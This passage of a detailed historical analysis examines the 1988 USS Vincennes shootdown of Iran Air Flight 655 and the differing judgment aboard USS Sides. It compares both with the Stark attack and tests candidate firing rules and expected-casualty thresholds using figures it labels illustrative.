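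Rogers claimed that track number 4474 had added to his sense of threat when it reappeared, with the supposed F-14 about 20 miles away. David Evans, who re-examined the case for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1993, objected that Rogers had already announced he would fire at 20 miles, so the second track cannot have caused that plan. Evans is right about the plan, but Rogers did not fire at 20 miles. He let the aircraft approach for more than another minute before he turned the key, and a wrong report in that interval could still have influenced him.

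The second track may have contributed to some operators' early impressions and to the speed they remembered. It does not explain the coordinator's calls in the last half-minute, which gave the airliner's correct range but a false altitude. It also does not explain why the crew identified the airliner as an F-14, because they had done so before 4474 reappeared.

### Crowe's defence of the decision

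Admiral Crowe endorsed Fogarty's findings and went further in defending Rogers. Crowe wrote that, given what Rogers believed, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". The aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute, and Rogers had to fire before it came much closer than 10 miles if he wanted time for another shot. He had less than five minutes to act after learning of the aircraft.

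Crowe also argued that none of the crew's errors had been critical. The transponder code would not have settled the matter, because an attacker can send a civil code or none, as the Iranian F-4s had done on 18 April. An attacker might well fly in an airway too. He thought even the mistaken report of a descent was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Without the errors, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield during a gunfight, was heading straight for him and was not answering.

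Crist disagreed about the descent. He supported the decision to fire, but thought that Golf Whiskey's last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe's reasoning is open to question because he considered each error separately. Any one of them might have made little difference, but Rogers received them together, and each made the others more believable. Without the errors, he would have known of a silent aircraft climbing along an airway and sending a civil code.

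If Rogers would still have fired at that aircraft, as Crowe implies, any airliner from Bandar Abbas that flew over the battle without answering the radio would have been at risk. Fogarty's team nearly accepted this when they wrote that any aircraft approaching an American ship could be considered a threat unless somebody identified it by eye. They thought airliners would be safer above 25,000 feet, but Flight 655 was cleared only to 14,000.

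### The cruiser's own speed

Evans accepted that Rogers was short of time but argued that Rogers was himself responsible for that. The official findings focus on the last five minutes, whereas Evans asked why an Aegis cruiser was in a gunfight with small boats near the Iranian coast. He found that the cruiser had been steaming towards the boats at top speed for half an hour.

Rogers told Evans that he had gone north because the boats had fired on his helicopter and he wanted to bring it back under the protection of the ship's missiles. Evans replied that the helicopter could fly at three times the ship's speed and that the missiles already covered it. The helicopter's pilot had also admitted under oath that he had flown within two to three miles of the boats, although his orders were to stay at least four miles away.

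The order of events matters most for the claim of self-defence. According to the summary of Fogarty's findings, boats turned towards the American ships and Rogers then asked for permission to fire. But in the detailed timeline by Fogarty's team, Rogers asked at 0639 and received permission at 0641, and Evans cites Crowe's 1992 testimony to Congress that the boats turned at 0642. Fogarty's fuller text also states that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement, which Evans says the unclassified version left out. Rogers continued to deny the entry. Crowe defended it as innocent passage, the right of ships to cross another state's waters peacefully, but Evans pointed out that Rogers "wasn't passing anywhere".

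Evans drew heavily on interviews with Captain David Carlson of the Sides, an outspoken critic of Rogers, but his case against the official sequence rests mainly on the ship's data, Crowe's testimony and a video that Navy journalists filmed on the cruiser's bridge. Evans also shows how much Crowe left out when he listed the gunfight among the problems that Rogers "could not control".

A ship covers 15 miles in half an hour at 30 knots, and the airliner needed more than two minutes to fly that far. If the Vincennes had approached more slowly and stayed 15 miles further from the airfield, Rogers would have had roughly that much longer to decide, and he might not have been fighting the boats at the same time. The extra time would not have moved the identification supervisor's range setting off the runway or made Golf Whiskey look at his display, but it would have given somebody a better chance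 to act on Montford's suggestion.

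## What did the Sides conclude about the same aircraft, and what does that prove?

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, decided that Flight 655 was no threat, but he still believed it was an F-14. Some of his crew recognised it as an airliner, by their own account a minute or more before the Vincennes fired, but he learned this only after the missiles hit. Nobody aboard the Sides passed either judgment to the Vincennes, so Captain Rogers heard only one correct opinion, Lieutenant Montford's. The case is weak evidence about which captain had better judgment, because the aircraft was heading for Rogers's ship, not Carlson's. It is better evidence that two ships can exchange data without telling each other what they have concluded from it.

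### The other radar picture

On the morning of 3 July the Sides was passing through the Strait of Hormuz from east to west to meet a merchant ship it was due to escort. Carlson described the morning to David Evans in June 1992, and Evans's article for the U.S. Naval Institute is the fullest source. The destroyer squadron's staff in Bahrain twice told Carlson to hurry towards the Vincennes and twice cancelled the order. When the Vincennes's helicopter reported gunfire, Carlson sent sailors with small arms on deck. When Rogers received permission to shoot at the Iranian boats, Carlson sent his own crew to general quarters. He told his executive officer he was afraid that they "might have to massacre some boats".

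Both ships were at battle stations when the airliner took off, so their readiness condition does not explain why the captains judged the aircraft differently.

The Sides's crew were the only other Americans nearby who had the aircraft on their own radar. According to U.S. Department of Defense investigators, the frigate Elmer Montgomery, which was fighting alongside the Vincennes, never detected it. Neither did the crew of a radar plane that the carrier Forrestal launched at 0647. The Sides picked it up at about 0648, roughly 32 miles to the north at 1,500 feet.

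The Sides's long-range radar, like the Stark's, could not measure height. Its crew must have obtained the altitude from the aircraft's transponder, which reported it automatically, from a fire-control radar once it had locked on, or from the tracks that other ships sent over Link 11. The Vincennes was sending correct altitudes over Link 11, 8,500 feet at 0651 and 10,500 feet at 0653. Some of the figures that convinced Carlson the aircraft was climbing may therefore have come from the Vincennes, whose crew told Rogers it was descending.

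### From 3,000 feet to 11,000

In Carlson's account, his TAO, Lieutenant Richard Thomas, told him that the Vincennes had designated a contact from Bandar Abbas as an F-14. Carlson glanced at the display and saw an aircraft at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots. He asked whether the ship's receivers had detected any radar from it, and they had not. He asked whether anyone was talking to it. The Sides and the Vincennes had each called it on both emergency frequencies without an answer.

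Carlson then ordered his crew to illuminate the aircraft with fire-control radar. He told Evans that this was the usual way to turn back Iranian military aircraft, and that their pilots went home when it happened. This pilot flew on. Carlson looked again and saw that the aircraft was higher and faster, but it was still silent and showed no radar. He said aloud that it was not a threat. Thomas looked puzzled, so Carlson gave his reasons. The aircraft was climbing, it was slow, it was emitting nothing, it was in the middle of the space the Sides's missiles could reach, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship.

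The aircraft's failure to react when illuminated made it more likely to be an airliner, but Carlson did not draw that inference. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten Iranian fighter pilots turned away when a ship illuminated them. An airline pilot would never notice the beam, so a lack of reaction would be ten times as likely from an airliner as from a fighter. The lack of reaction also made the aircraft more dangerous if it was a fighter.

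Carlson could infer something about the pilot's intentions from the aircraft's speed, but not whether it was an F-14 or an Airbus. Fogarty's team found that Iranian F-14s flew at 350 to 400 knots on patrol and at 500 to 550 when intercepting other aircraft. An Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370. An aircraft at 350 knots was therefore probably not making a fast attack, but it could have been either type.

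Carlson's recollections fit the Vincennes's tapes fairly well on altitude and less well on the order of events. The airliner was at 3,000 feet between 0648 and 0649, but the Vincennes first reported an F-14 to the flagship at 0650, when the aircraft had passed 6,000 feet. The tapes also recorded a "weapons on target" message from the Sides over Link 11 at 0648, so the frigate's crew had locked on to the aircraft two minutes before the F-14 report. Thomas testified that he ordered the lock-on when he saw the aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, but he also testified that the F-14 report first alerted him to it. Most likely the crew first treated it as one more contact from Iran and were already watching it when they heard it called an F-14.

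The timing of Carlson's judgment is also uncertain. He told Evans that he had already judged the aircraft harmless when he heard, at 0651, that the Vincennes would fire. Fogarty's team placed his judgment at 0653, when he noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian P-3 patrol plane to the west. He may have made the judgment twice, since he remembered going through his reasons again after the announcement. If he made it only at 0653, he had about one minute to object instead of three.

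### How strong were Carlson's reasons?

In 1988, Fogarty's team recorded four reasons for Carlson's judgment: how far from the Sides the aircraft would pass, what an F-14 could do to a ship, the lack of radar emissions, and precedent. The passing distance, the one reason that would not have helped Rogers, is missing from the account Carlson gave Evans four years later. The 1988 record does not mention the climb or the speed, but Fogarty's team gave his reasons in a single sentence and may have left some out.

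At 0648 the aircraft was about 32 miles from the Sides, flying 27 to 35 degrees off the direct line to the ship, which puts its closest point of approach at 15 to 18 miles (32 × sin 27° ≈ 15 and 32 × sin 35° ≈ 18). A console operator on the Sides remembered it at about 15 miles, on a course parallel to the ship's. If the frigate's missiles reached 17 miles, as MaritimeQuest reports, the aircraft was nearer the edge of the missile envelope than the middle, which makes Carlson's remark about the envelope a little generous.

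Carlson was right about precedent. Iranian aircraft and warships had attacked shipping 187 times since March 1984, and fighters had made most of those attacks, but Fogarty's team knew of no bombing attack by an F-14. In the most recent confirmed air attack, in February 1988, two F-4s fired Maverick missiles at a Liberian tanker. When the F-14s moved to Bandar Abbas, the Gulf command warned its ships of an increased threat to "allied aircraft" but did not mention a threat to ships.

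Other messages supported a more cautious view. On 20 June the command told the Vincennes that Iran was working hard on ways to attack ships, including by adapting air-defence weapons. Precedent had also reassured the Stark's crew. The pilot of an F-14 carrying Mavericks would not have needed radar but would have had to keep his target in sight, and visibility that morning was about eight to ten miles. Of Carlson's reasons, only the passing distance would have ruled out a suicide attack, which the Gulf orders ranked as the most serious threat.

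### The "haj flight"

American sailors often called Iran Air's regular flights from Bandar Abbas across the Gulf "haj" flights, after the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. One of the Sides's crew told Fogarty's investigators that he had called track 4131 by radio, read its altitude as 7,000 feet and its civil code as 6707, and concluded that it was a haj flight. A second man remembered the same conclusion and said they had both reported it to Thomas, who did not recall hearing it. A third man remembered growing excitement and yelling in the CIC about "COMAIR" when the track was at about 11,000 feet.

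Carlson put the recognition later. He told Evans that specialists "back in the corner" of his CIC had identified the aircraft, and Evans wrote that they did so at virtually the same instant that the Vincennes fired. Carlson remembered them exclaiming that Rogers had shot down an airliner.

The crew's version is probably closer to the truth. They gave their evidence within weeks, and Carlson had not been part of their conversation. The altitudes they remembered match the tapes, which put the airliner at 7,000 feet at 0651 and 11,230 feet at 0653, both before the launch at 06:54:22. But they already knew that the aircraft had been an airliner, which gave them a reason to remember recognising it early, and the investigators had to estimate some of the times. Even so, the evidence suggests that they recognised it between one and three minutes before the launch.

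The Sides crew could recognise the flight because they had a list of codes that airliners used. The Gulf command had not given its ships these codes, and Fogarty's team found that each ship had only what earlier ships had passed down. The team's exhibits include the list kept at the weapons control officer's console on the Sides. Crew members remembered this aircraft's code as 6700, 6707 or 6710. It was actually 6760, but any code in the 6700s indicated an airliner.

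About 40 seconds before the launch, an operator on the Sides made the last radio call to the airliner on the international emergency frequency. Evans writes that the Navy, in its report to the International Civil Aviation Organization, described this as the only American call the pilot could not have mistaken for a call to someone else. In Fogarty's timeline, the call is addressed to an aircraft about 15 miles from the Vincennes that was transmitting Mode III code 6700.

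The operator making the same kind of call from the Vincennes was about to give a final warning when he heard another ship, presumably the Sides, come on the air. If the Sides's operator read out the code, somebody in the Vincennes's CIC heard it about 20 seconds before Rogers turned the firing key. It would have meant little to him unless he knew that codes in the 6700s belonged to airliners.

Cox writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner. Carlson's own accounts are better evidence, because he had good reason to claim more than he did if he wanted credit for getting it right. In 1988 he gave the capability of an F-14 as one of his reasons, which would have been irrelevant if he had thought the aircraft was an Airbus. In 1992 he said he wished he had told his crew that the contact did not "smell like an F-14".

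### Why Carlson did not object

Carlson was astonished to hear that the Vincennes would shoot at 20 miles. He checked the aircraft again and saw that it was climbing through about 7,000 feet. Then he began to doubt himself because, he told Evans, Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team aboard and "must know something I don't know". He was still trying to work out where he had gone wrong when the Vincennes fired. Cox also writes that Carlson assumed the cruiser had better information and so did not transmit his assessment.

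A frigate captain generally had good grounds for that assumption. But the two captains differed on what type of aircraft this was and whether it was climbing, and on those questions Aegis gave the Vincennes's crew nothing that would have overturned Carlson's view. The intelligence team didn't help either, since it had probably raised the first false F-14 alert. Carlson could not have known this, nor that Rogers might be hearing that the aircraft was descending.

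Rear Admiral Less in Bahrain also trusted the equipment. Fogarty's team listed Less's confidence in Rogers and in the Aegis system's capability among the reasons he agreed to the engagement. Carlson's trust is more striking because he already had a low opinion of the way Rogers handled his ship, yet he still assumed that its sensors had given Rogers better information.

Carlson later accepted part of the blame. In a September 1989 article in the Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*, he wrote that he had wondered aloud in disbelief at the Vincennes's announcement but "did not do the one thing that might have helped", which was to push for another look at the aircraft's transponder code (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*). Three years later he told Evans that if he had questioned the F-14 label aloud, his specialists might have spoken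 up, and he might then have told Rogers that the aircraft looked like an airliner.

The first part of that is very plausible, because two of Rogers's men testified that they already had the answer, and they were in the same room. It is harder to say what Rogers would have done with it.

Carlson also said he had told the investigators that there was enough information to prevent the shootdown if it had been properly processed, and he complained that they never addressed this. The released report supports his complaint, since its opinions mention the Sides only twice, once as a ship under Rogers's control and once in a remark about radar receivers. Carlson's explanation was that the Navy could not blame him without also blaming Rogers, and then Less for giving permission. A simpler possible explanation is that Fogarty's team, by its own account, focused on the information available to Rogers,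 and the Sides's judgment never reached him. That focus kept the question of why it never reached him out of the inquiry's conclusions.

### The Alborz and the "Robo Cruiser"

Carlson's low opinion of Rogers went back a month. On 2 June, the second day of the Vincennes's first Gulf patrol, the Iranian frigate Alborz stopped a bulk carrier, the Vevey, and sent a party aboard to search for war material bound for Iraq, as international law allowed. The Sides was on its way out of the Gulf, still under Captain Robert Hattan. Carlson had arrived by helicopter four days earlier to relieve him, and both men were in the CIC.

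Hattan thought the Vincennes was too close to the Iranian frigate. The Vincennes then took tactical control of the Sides, and Rogers ordered Hattan to take up a position about 1,500 yards behind the Iranian frigate. Hattan protested over the radio that this would inflame the situation. He was thinking about how things looked to the Iranian captain, who was alone, was acting legally, and belonged to a navy that had lost much of its strength to American ships six weeks before. A cruiser was already close by, a second warship was joining it, an American reconnaissance aircraft was due overhead, and two more American warships were coming up behind the Sides.

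The Iranians fired warning shots at a civilian helicopter carrying an American television crew. Hattan recommended backing off, and the headquarters in Bahrain agreed. It released the Sides from Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to stand back and watch.

This version comes from Carlson, and Hattan confirmed it to Evans by telephone. In his memoir Rogers dated the encounter to 14 June, during his second patrol, and wrote that "no one wanted to escalate the problem". He conceded to Evans that the date was wrong. Carlson thought the error was more than clerical, because a confrontation on Rogers's first patrol made him look like a "loose cannon". Evans points out that the formal investigation omitted the encounter, and the released findings record only that the ship was on patrol in the strait that week. But the list of exhibits includes messages of 2 June from the Vincennes and the Elmer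 Montgomery, one of them about a "board/seizure", so the investigators had papers on it.

Evans writes that the encounter led the Sides's crew to start calling the Vincennes "Robocruiser". Carlson's 1989 article spells it "Robo Cruiser" and adds that officers had begun talking about the ship's behaviour. He guessed that the Vincennes's crew felt a need to prove the worth of Aegis in the Gulf. Cox says the nickname referred both to the ship's technology and to Rogers's aggressive handling of it, and that Rogers had repeatedly lobbied Less for a more active role than air defence. Rogers rejected the charge, telling Evans, "We weren't leaning on our toes trying to create a problem."

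After Carlson's article appeared, a former analyst at a Navy tactical school wrote to him that Rogers had broken the rules of engagement in training wargames. The analyst wrote more than a year after the shootdown, and Evans does not name him. Fogarty, however, recorded that the Vincennes's crew had completed three exercises in May 1988 designed to test how they applied the Gulf rules, and that the Navy gave the ship its highest readiness rating.

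The encounter of 2 June is good evidence of how the captains approached Iranian ships. Hattan and Carlson worried about frightening an Iranian captain into a mistake, while Rogers, on their account, preferred to close in. That preference helps explain why the Vincennes was in a gunfight on 3 July. The encounter is much weaker evidence about aircraft, since Rogers at first held fire at the airliner. The destroyer Spruance, not the Vincennes, challenged the most aircraft in the month before the shootdown, although its station at the eastern entrance to the strait may explain the difference.

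### Eighteen miles to one side

Carlson's reasons for calm did not all apply to Rogers's ship.

| What reassured Carlson | Did it apply to the Vincennes? |
|---|---|
| The aircraft would pass about 15 miles or more away | No; it was flying almost straight at the cruiser |
| It was climbing | Yes, but Rogers heard that it was descending |
| It was slow | Yes, but Rogers heard that it was speeding up |
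| It showed no radar emissions | Yes, and this was why Rogers held fire at 20 miles; but a pilot could launch a Maverick without radar |
| It was within reach of the ship's missiles | Yes, but Rogers expected them to be less effective inside 10 miles |
| No F-14 had attacked a ship | Yes, but intelligence messages warned that Iran was adapting its aircraft |

All of these facts except the passing distance were also true for the Vincennes. If Rogers had received the same figures as Carlson, he would have had most of Carlson's reasons, but an unidentified aircraft would still have been coming straight at him.

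Waiting also carried little risk for Carlson. If the aircraft had turned towards the Sides from 15 miles away at 380 knots, it would have taken more than two minutes to arrive, and his crew already had a fire-control radar on it. Rogers had no such margin, and he was fighting the boats as well. Nobody can tell, even from Carlson's own account, what he would have decided on the Vincennes.

The evidence from July 1988 covers the lock-on, the climb, the haj flight and Carlson's four reasons. His doubts about his own reading come from later statements, in 1989 and 1992, when he was publicly disputing Rogers's version of events. They are still believable, because a man defending his own record is unlikely to have invented a failure to speak up.

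Rogers's reply complicates Carlson's main regret. In his memoir, which Evans quotes, Rogers says that just before authorising the missiles he asked again whether the aircraft was sending a military code, and that his crew "reaffirmed" it. Fogarty's timeline does not include this exchange, and nobody recorded the ship's internal circuits. If it happened, Rogers did almost exactly what Carlson blamed himself for not doing, and got a wrong answer. Asking again works only if somebody rechecks the data and is willing to contradict the label. On the Sides, two men had rechecked the data, but their captain had not heard them. On the Vincennes, the coordinator had queried the aircraft a second time and kept the F-14 label.

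### How an objection could have reached the Vincennes

Link 11 gave the two crews the same track, under a number that came from the Sides, but did not show either crew how the other had interpreted it. The ships could share a wrong identification as easily as a correct altitude, and Carlson accepted that the aircraft was an F-14 because the Vincennes had called it one. The Vincennes's system also received a message that the Sides had weapons on the target. One of the Sides's crew remembered Thomas reporting "birds affirm" over the command radio circuit, meaning that a ship has missiles ready for a target. These signals would have suggested to anyone on the Vincennes who noticed them that the Sides agreed.

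Carlson's voice radio was working, since he had heard the Vincennes's announcement on it, but the command arrangements made it awkward to use for an objection. At 0650 or 0651 the destroyer squadron commander put the Sides under Rogers's tactical control, so Carlson would have had to contradict his own tactical commander while Rogers was fighting a gun battle. The watch plan also made Golf Whiskey, Rogers's air-defence adviser, responsible for passing the Sides's view of the air to the flagship, so a second opinion would normally have gone through the man who had already reported an F-14.

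Rogers might have discounted a call from the Sides, as he had discounted Montford's remark. But Carlson could have offered more evidence than Montford did. He had a separate radar contact, and if he had asked his crew, he could also have reported a transponder code that matched an airliner. Less was perhaps the better person to persuade. He had already attached one condition to the engagement, and a call on the command circuit, which his staff were monitoring, could have led him to add another. The headquarters in Bahrain had supported the captain of the Sides when he protested by radio on 2 June, but it received no protest from the ship on 3 July, and Less had only the Vincennes's reports to go on.

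## Could one firing rule have been right for both aircraft?

A short rule for when to fire would have led both crews to shoot, the Stark's at a real attacker and the Vincennes's at an airliner. Extra conditions could have distinguished the two aircraft, but most depended on data the crews lacked or misread, and an attacker who knew the conditions could have got around them.

### Closing, near and silent

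Suppose standing orders tell a crew to fire at an aircraft that is getting closer, is on course to pass within five miles of the ship and has not answered two radio calls. The crew fires when the aircraft is 20 miles away, the distance at which Golf Whiskey said the Vincennes would engage.

The Mirage was closing, and according to the Department of the Navy, the Stark's crew had predicted a pass at 4 miles even before it turned almost directly towards them at 2105. The Stark sent no radio call until both missiles were in the air, so to test the rule we have to assume that Moncrief agreed to the petty officer's request at 2103 to radio the Mirage, and that the pilot ignored two calls. This favours the rule, since a pilot who heard the ship might well have answered or turned away. Even then, the crew would have fired about 25 seconds too late to prevent the first launch, which came at 22.5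 miles, while the Stark's own missiles could not reach beyond 17.

Flight 655 was also closing and silent. U.S. Department of Defense investigators wrote that it approached on a constant bearing, which would mean a collision course. But in their timeline, the bearing held near 025 degrees only until the aircraft was about 28 miles away, then moved to 018 at 16 miles, 010 at 10 miles and 001 at 8 miles. The positions at 16 and 10 miles imply that the airliner would have passed about three and a half miles from the cruiser. That is inside the rule's five-mile limit, so a crew following the rule would have fired more than a minute before Rogers did.

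Both crews were therefore tracking an aircraft predicted to pass at nearly the same distance. Moncrief kept waiting when the predicted distance was 4 miles, while the Vincennes's officers believed the aircraft was coming straight at them when it was about 3.5. A rule that allowed firing only if the predicted distance was under 2 miles would, in theory, have spared the airliner. But a pilot 20 miles away could have put the aircraft on a course straight at the ship by turning ten degrees.

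An aircraft's failure to answer radio calls was even weaker evidence. The Gulf command briefed arriving ships that, on the military distress frequency, "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". A crew that believed this would learn nothing from an unanswered call there.

Under the Gulf operation order, a crew whose radio calls went unanswered was to lock on with fire-control radar, turn the ship to bring weapons to bear, fire flares, flash searchlights, train the guns and fire warning shots. If the pilot kept coming and the crew was confident that he had received the warning, it could then turn to the order's paragraph on self-defence. Fogarty's team accepted that nobody can know whether a pilot has heard a challenge unless he replies or turns away. A crew that read the order strictly might therefore never have been confident that either aircraft's pilot had received the warning.

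Moving the firing line out to 30 miles would have helped against the Mirage, but only for a ship with missiles like the Vincennes's. The Mirage would have crossed the line about 25 seconds after its turn and launched 75 seconds later. The Vincennes's missiles took 21 seconds to reach the airliner 8 miles away, so at that pace they would have needed about a minute to reach the Mirage at 22 miles, leaving the crew some 15 seconds to spare. With the same line, the Vincennes would have fired at Flight 655 four minutes after take-off, about when Lieutenant Montford suggested that it might be an airliner. A longer line prevents some missed attacks but causes more false alarms.

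### Altitude, transponder codes and radar

We can add conditions to the rule one at a time, starting with altitude: the crew holds fire if the aircraft is climbing. Fogarty's team called altitude one of the most useful signs that a pilot has no hostile intent, because in confined waters a ship's weapons can act faster than its sensors can identify aircraft. According to the Vincennes's tapes, Flight 655 climbed all the way, so the crew would have held fire. According to the reports that reached Rogers, the crew would have held fire at 20 miles and fired inside 15, when he began to hear that the aircraft was descending.

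The Stark's long-range radar did not measure altitude, so the rule must also cover an unknown altitude. If the crew treats it as a threat, they fire at the Mirage, and if they treat it as harmless, they hold fire. They could have found the altitude by locking on with a fire-control radar, but they did that only seconds before the first missile hit.

An attacker could get around this condition by climbing until late in his approach. From 13,000 feet and nine miles, which Admiral Crowe thought was still dangerous, a pilot flying at 380 knots could dive at about 13 degrees and reach the ship in less than a minute and a half.

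Another possible rule is to hold fire if the aircraft sends only a civil-type transponder code. The automatic Aegis queries received only Mode III replies from Flight 655, so a crew using them would have held fire, but a crew relying on the identification supervisor's console would have fired. The Stark's crew had already identified the Mirage as an Iraqi F-1, so they would have learned little from a code.

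Fogarty's team considered Mode III the least reliable mode because any pilot can send it. They fully trusted only Mode IV, an encrypted mode that identifies friendly military aircraft but cannot pick out an airliner. Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along airways, as Iraqi pilots did on missions to attack ships. A message from the American defence attaché's office in Muscat, attached to the investigation, is headed "Iranian aircraft mimics U.S. IFF squawks", meaning transponder codes. Airliners also changed codes as they crossed the Gulf, which added to the confusion.

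Finally, suppose the rule is to fire only after detecting a fighter's radar. The Stark detected the Mirage's radar before the pilot launched, so its crew would have fired. No American ship detected radar signals from Flight 655, so the Vincennes would have held fire, as Rogers did at 20 miles for that reason.

| Rule | Mirage | Flight 655, from the tapes | Flight 655, as Rogers heard it |
|---|---|---|---|
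| Closing, near and silent | Fire, if the pilot ignored earlier calls | Fire | Fire |
| The same, but hold if climbing | Depends on how the crew treats an unknown altitude | Hold | Hold at 20 miles, fire inside 15 |
| The same, but hold if the code is civil | Fire | Hold | Fire |
| The same, but hold if there is no fighter radar | Fire | Hold | Hold |

Only the radar condition gives the right answer for both aircraft based on the information the ships' crews had at the time. That is modest support for it, because almost any feature that differs between two cases will separate them. The condition would also have failed against Iran's more than 1,000 Maverick missiles, which a pilot could launch without radar from up to 13 miles away, or from 8 to 10 miles in the haze of 3 July.

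An Iranian pilot who climbed along the airway with his radar off, sending a civil code, would have satisfied every condition for holding fire until he was almost in position to attack. The Gulf orders warned of attackers like this, who behaved normally until the last moment.

### A gun and a missile under the same order

Whether such a rule could safely run without a person depends on the weapon. A Phalanx set to fire automatically would not have endangered Flight 655. The missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship at 13,500 feet, while the gun has a maximum range of about three miles and an effective range of under one. If the airliner had flown on and passed three and a half miles to one side, it would still have been more than four miles from the gun. Even directly overhead, it would have been at nearly three times the gun's effective range.

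The same setting would have given the Stark's crew some chance against the Exocets. One automatic setting could have worked in both incidents, because most innocent aircraft stay outside the gun's short range and the crew would not have to judge those pilots' intentions.

A long-range missile has no such protection. If the Vincennes's crew had programmed their missiles to fire on any aircraft that was near, closing and silent, the airliner would have been destroyed sooner. If they had added the altitude or transponder condition, it would probably have survived, because the computer had the correct altitude and code throughout and would not have misread them to fit an expected F-14. The result depends on which conditions people write into the rule, and they must choose them before they know what the next attacker will imitate.

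The Vincennes had an alert for inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. Flight 655 seems to fit that description, but Fogarty's team found that no target set it off during the engagement. The team did not explain why in its released findings. The alert may have had a further condition, or the crew may have misunderstood what it covered.

### The odds at which firing costs fewer lives

A crew that cannot be certain can still ask how likely an attack must be before firing is expected to cost fewer lives than waiting. Let p be the probability of an attack, S the number of people on the ship who would die if the crew held fire, and C the number who would die if the crew shot down an innocent aircraft. Waiting costs p × S lives on average and firing costs (1 − p) × C. The two are equal when

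p = C / (C + S)

The figures below are illustrative and assume that firing always stops the attack and that every life counts equally. The 37 deaths are those on the Stark, and an F-14 carries two people.

| If the aircraft is not attacking, it is | Deaths if an attack succeeds | Firing costs fewer lives if an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| An airliner with 290 aboard | 37 | 89% |
| An airliner with 290 aboard | 400, roughly a cruiser's whole crew | 42% |
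| An F-14 | 37 | 5% |
| An F-14 | 400 | 0.5% |
| Probably an F-14, with one chance in ten of an airliner | 37 | 45% |

A captain may reasonably give extra weight to his own crew, whom he has a duty to protect. If he counts each sailor's life as three, the 89 per cent in the top row falls to 72 per cent. If his missile might miss, or if his ship might survive the attack anyway, the figures rise.

The largest difference comes from what kind of aircraft the crew thinks it would be shooting down by mistake. Calling Flight 655 an F-14 made an attack seem more likely and a mistake seem about 145 times less deadly. Rogers could therefore justify firing at an F-14 even if he thought an attack only modestly likely. This supports the investigators' view that his decision was reasonable given what he believed, and it places the important error earlier, in the identification.

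For the Stark, firing on an innocent aircraft would have killed one Iraqi pilot, while the attack killed 37 crew, so the threshold for firing was a 1 in 38 chance of attack, or just under 3 per cent. The 330 earlier missions suggested that the chance of attack from a passing Iraqi aircraft was lower than that, so by this measure Moncrief was right not to shoot at 2103. After the Mirage turned towards the ship with its radar on, the chance must have been well above 3 per cent. Shooting down a friendly country's pilot would also have done political harm. If that harm equalled ten further deaths, the threshold would be about 23 per cent. A radio call asking the pilot to identify himself would have risked no lives, so it needed no such threshold.

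### 150 challenges and ten airline flights

How likely was an aircraft from Bandar Abbas to be an airliner? The answer depends on which aircraft one counts.

In the month before the shootdown, American ships issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But ten airline flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas on 3 July, and F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. On those figures, airliners made up ten of every eleven departures. The F-4s there had also flown 25 two-plane patrols between 2 and 15 June, nearly two a day. If they kept up that rate, the airliners' share falls to a little over three-quarters.

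The two sets of figures conflict because crews mainly challenged aircraft that had already aroused suspicion. An operator who used the count of challenges to judge any aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas would have greatly underestimated the chance that it was an airliner. The count would be a better guide to an aircraft that had already behaved oddly, although it includes only two airliners.

An aircraft taking off at that hour was more likely to be a fighter than the daily totals imply. Flight 655 was the only airliner due out that morning, and F-14 patrols had begun at 0700 GMT on three of the previous eight days. The airliner took off late, at 0647, close to the time those patrols had started. Weighing one expected airliner against three patrols in eight days gives a 73 per cent chance that the aircraft was an airliner and a 27 per cent chance that it was a fighter.

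Suppose one fighter in ten leaving during a gunfight meant to attack. The true figure is unknown and probably lower, since none of the 125 Iranian military aircraft challenged that month is recorded as attacking a ship. The three sets of odds then give these results.

| What the crew believes | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths from firing |
|---|---|---|
| 73% airliner, 27% fighter | 1.0 | 212 |
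| Same mix as the 150 challenges | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Certainly an F-14 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

With the mix of aircraft from the challenges, firing becomes the less harmful choice once about 18 per cent of fighters are attackers. With the departure figures, firing is never the less harmful choice, even if every fighter means to attack.

The same odds bear on Crowe's argument that no single error by the crew was decisive. Initially, an airliner was about 27 times as likely as an attacker. An attacker had to become nearly eight times as likely as an airliner before firing would be expected to lose fewer lives than holding fire, so the evidence had to shift the odds about 210-fold. Suppose that a military code is 25 times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner whose reply an operator has misread, and that a reported descent is ten times as likely from an attacker. Neither shifts the odds enough alone,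 but together they shift them 250-fold.

That multiplication is valid only if the two reports are independent. If the tactical information coordinator called a descent because he already believed the aircraft was an F-14, his report added little, and the evidence fell far short of justifying fire. Rogers could not tell from his seat whether one report had led to the other. The ratios are invented, but the example shows how two errors that Crowe judged harmless individually could together reverse a decision.

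A rule also has to work on all the other flights. Oman's control centre handled at least 1,775 airline flights in one July week, or about 92,000 a year at that rate. If crews using a rule wrongly fired on one flight in 10,000, they would shoot down about nine airliners a year. That overstates the danger, since most flights never came near a warship, but a rule for such crowded airspace would still have to produce almost no false alarms.

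### "Never attacked" on two ships

Moncrief, the Stark's TAO, and Carlson, the captain of the Sides, both relied on the fact that aircraft like the one on their screens had never attacked an American ship. Moncrief could draw on 330 Iraqi missions, while the F-14 record available to Carlson comes to eight flights if one counts only the patrols from Bandar Abbas. Eight harmless flights are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent standard, with a risk of attack as high as 31 per cent on each, so on these numbers alone the Stark's crew had more reason to be calm.

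The two precedents were different, however. Iraqi Mirages had hit 40 ships in those 330 missions, so Moncrief and the rest of the Stark's crew were relying on the pilots not to choose an American ship. Carlson was relying on the record of the aircraft itself, since no F-14 was known to have bombed a ship of any nation.

A larger difference is what the two crews did after reaching their view. The Sides's crew challenged and illuminated the aircraft, and Carlson rechecked its altitude. He still believed it was harmless, but these checks could have shown he was wrong, and somebody was in a position to notice if the aircraft descended, turned towards the Sides or switched on a fighter's radar. The Stark's crew held a similar belief but did not test it. They took two minutes to notice the Mirage's turn, the one event that should have changed their minds.

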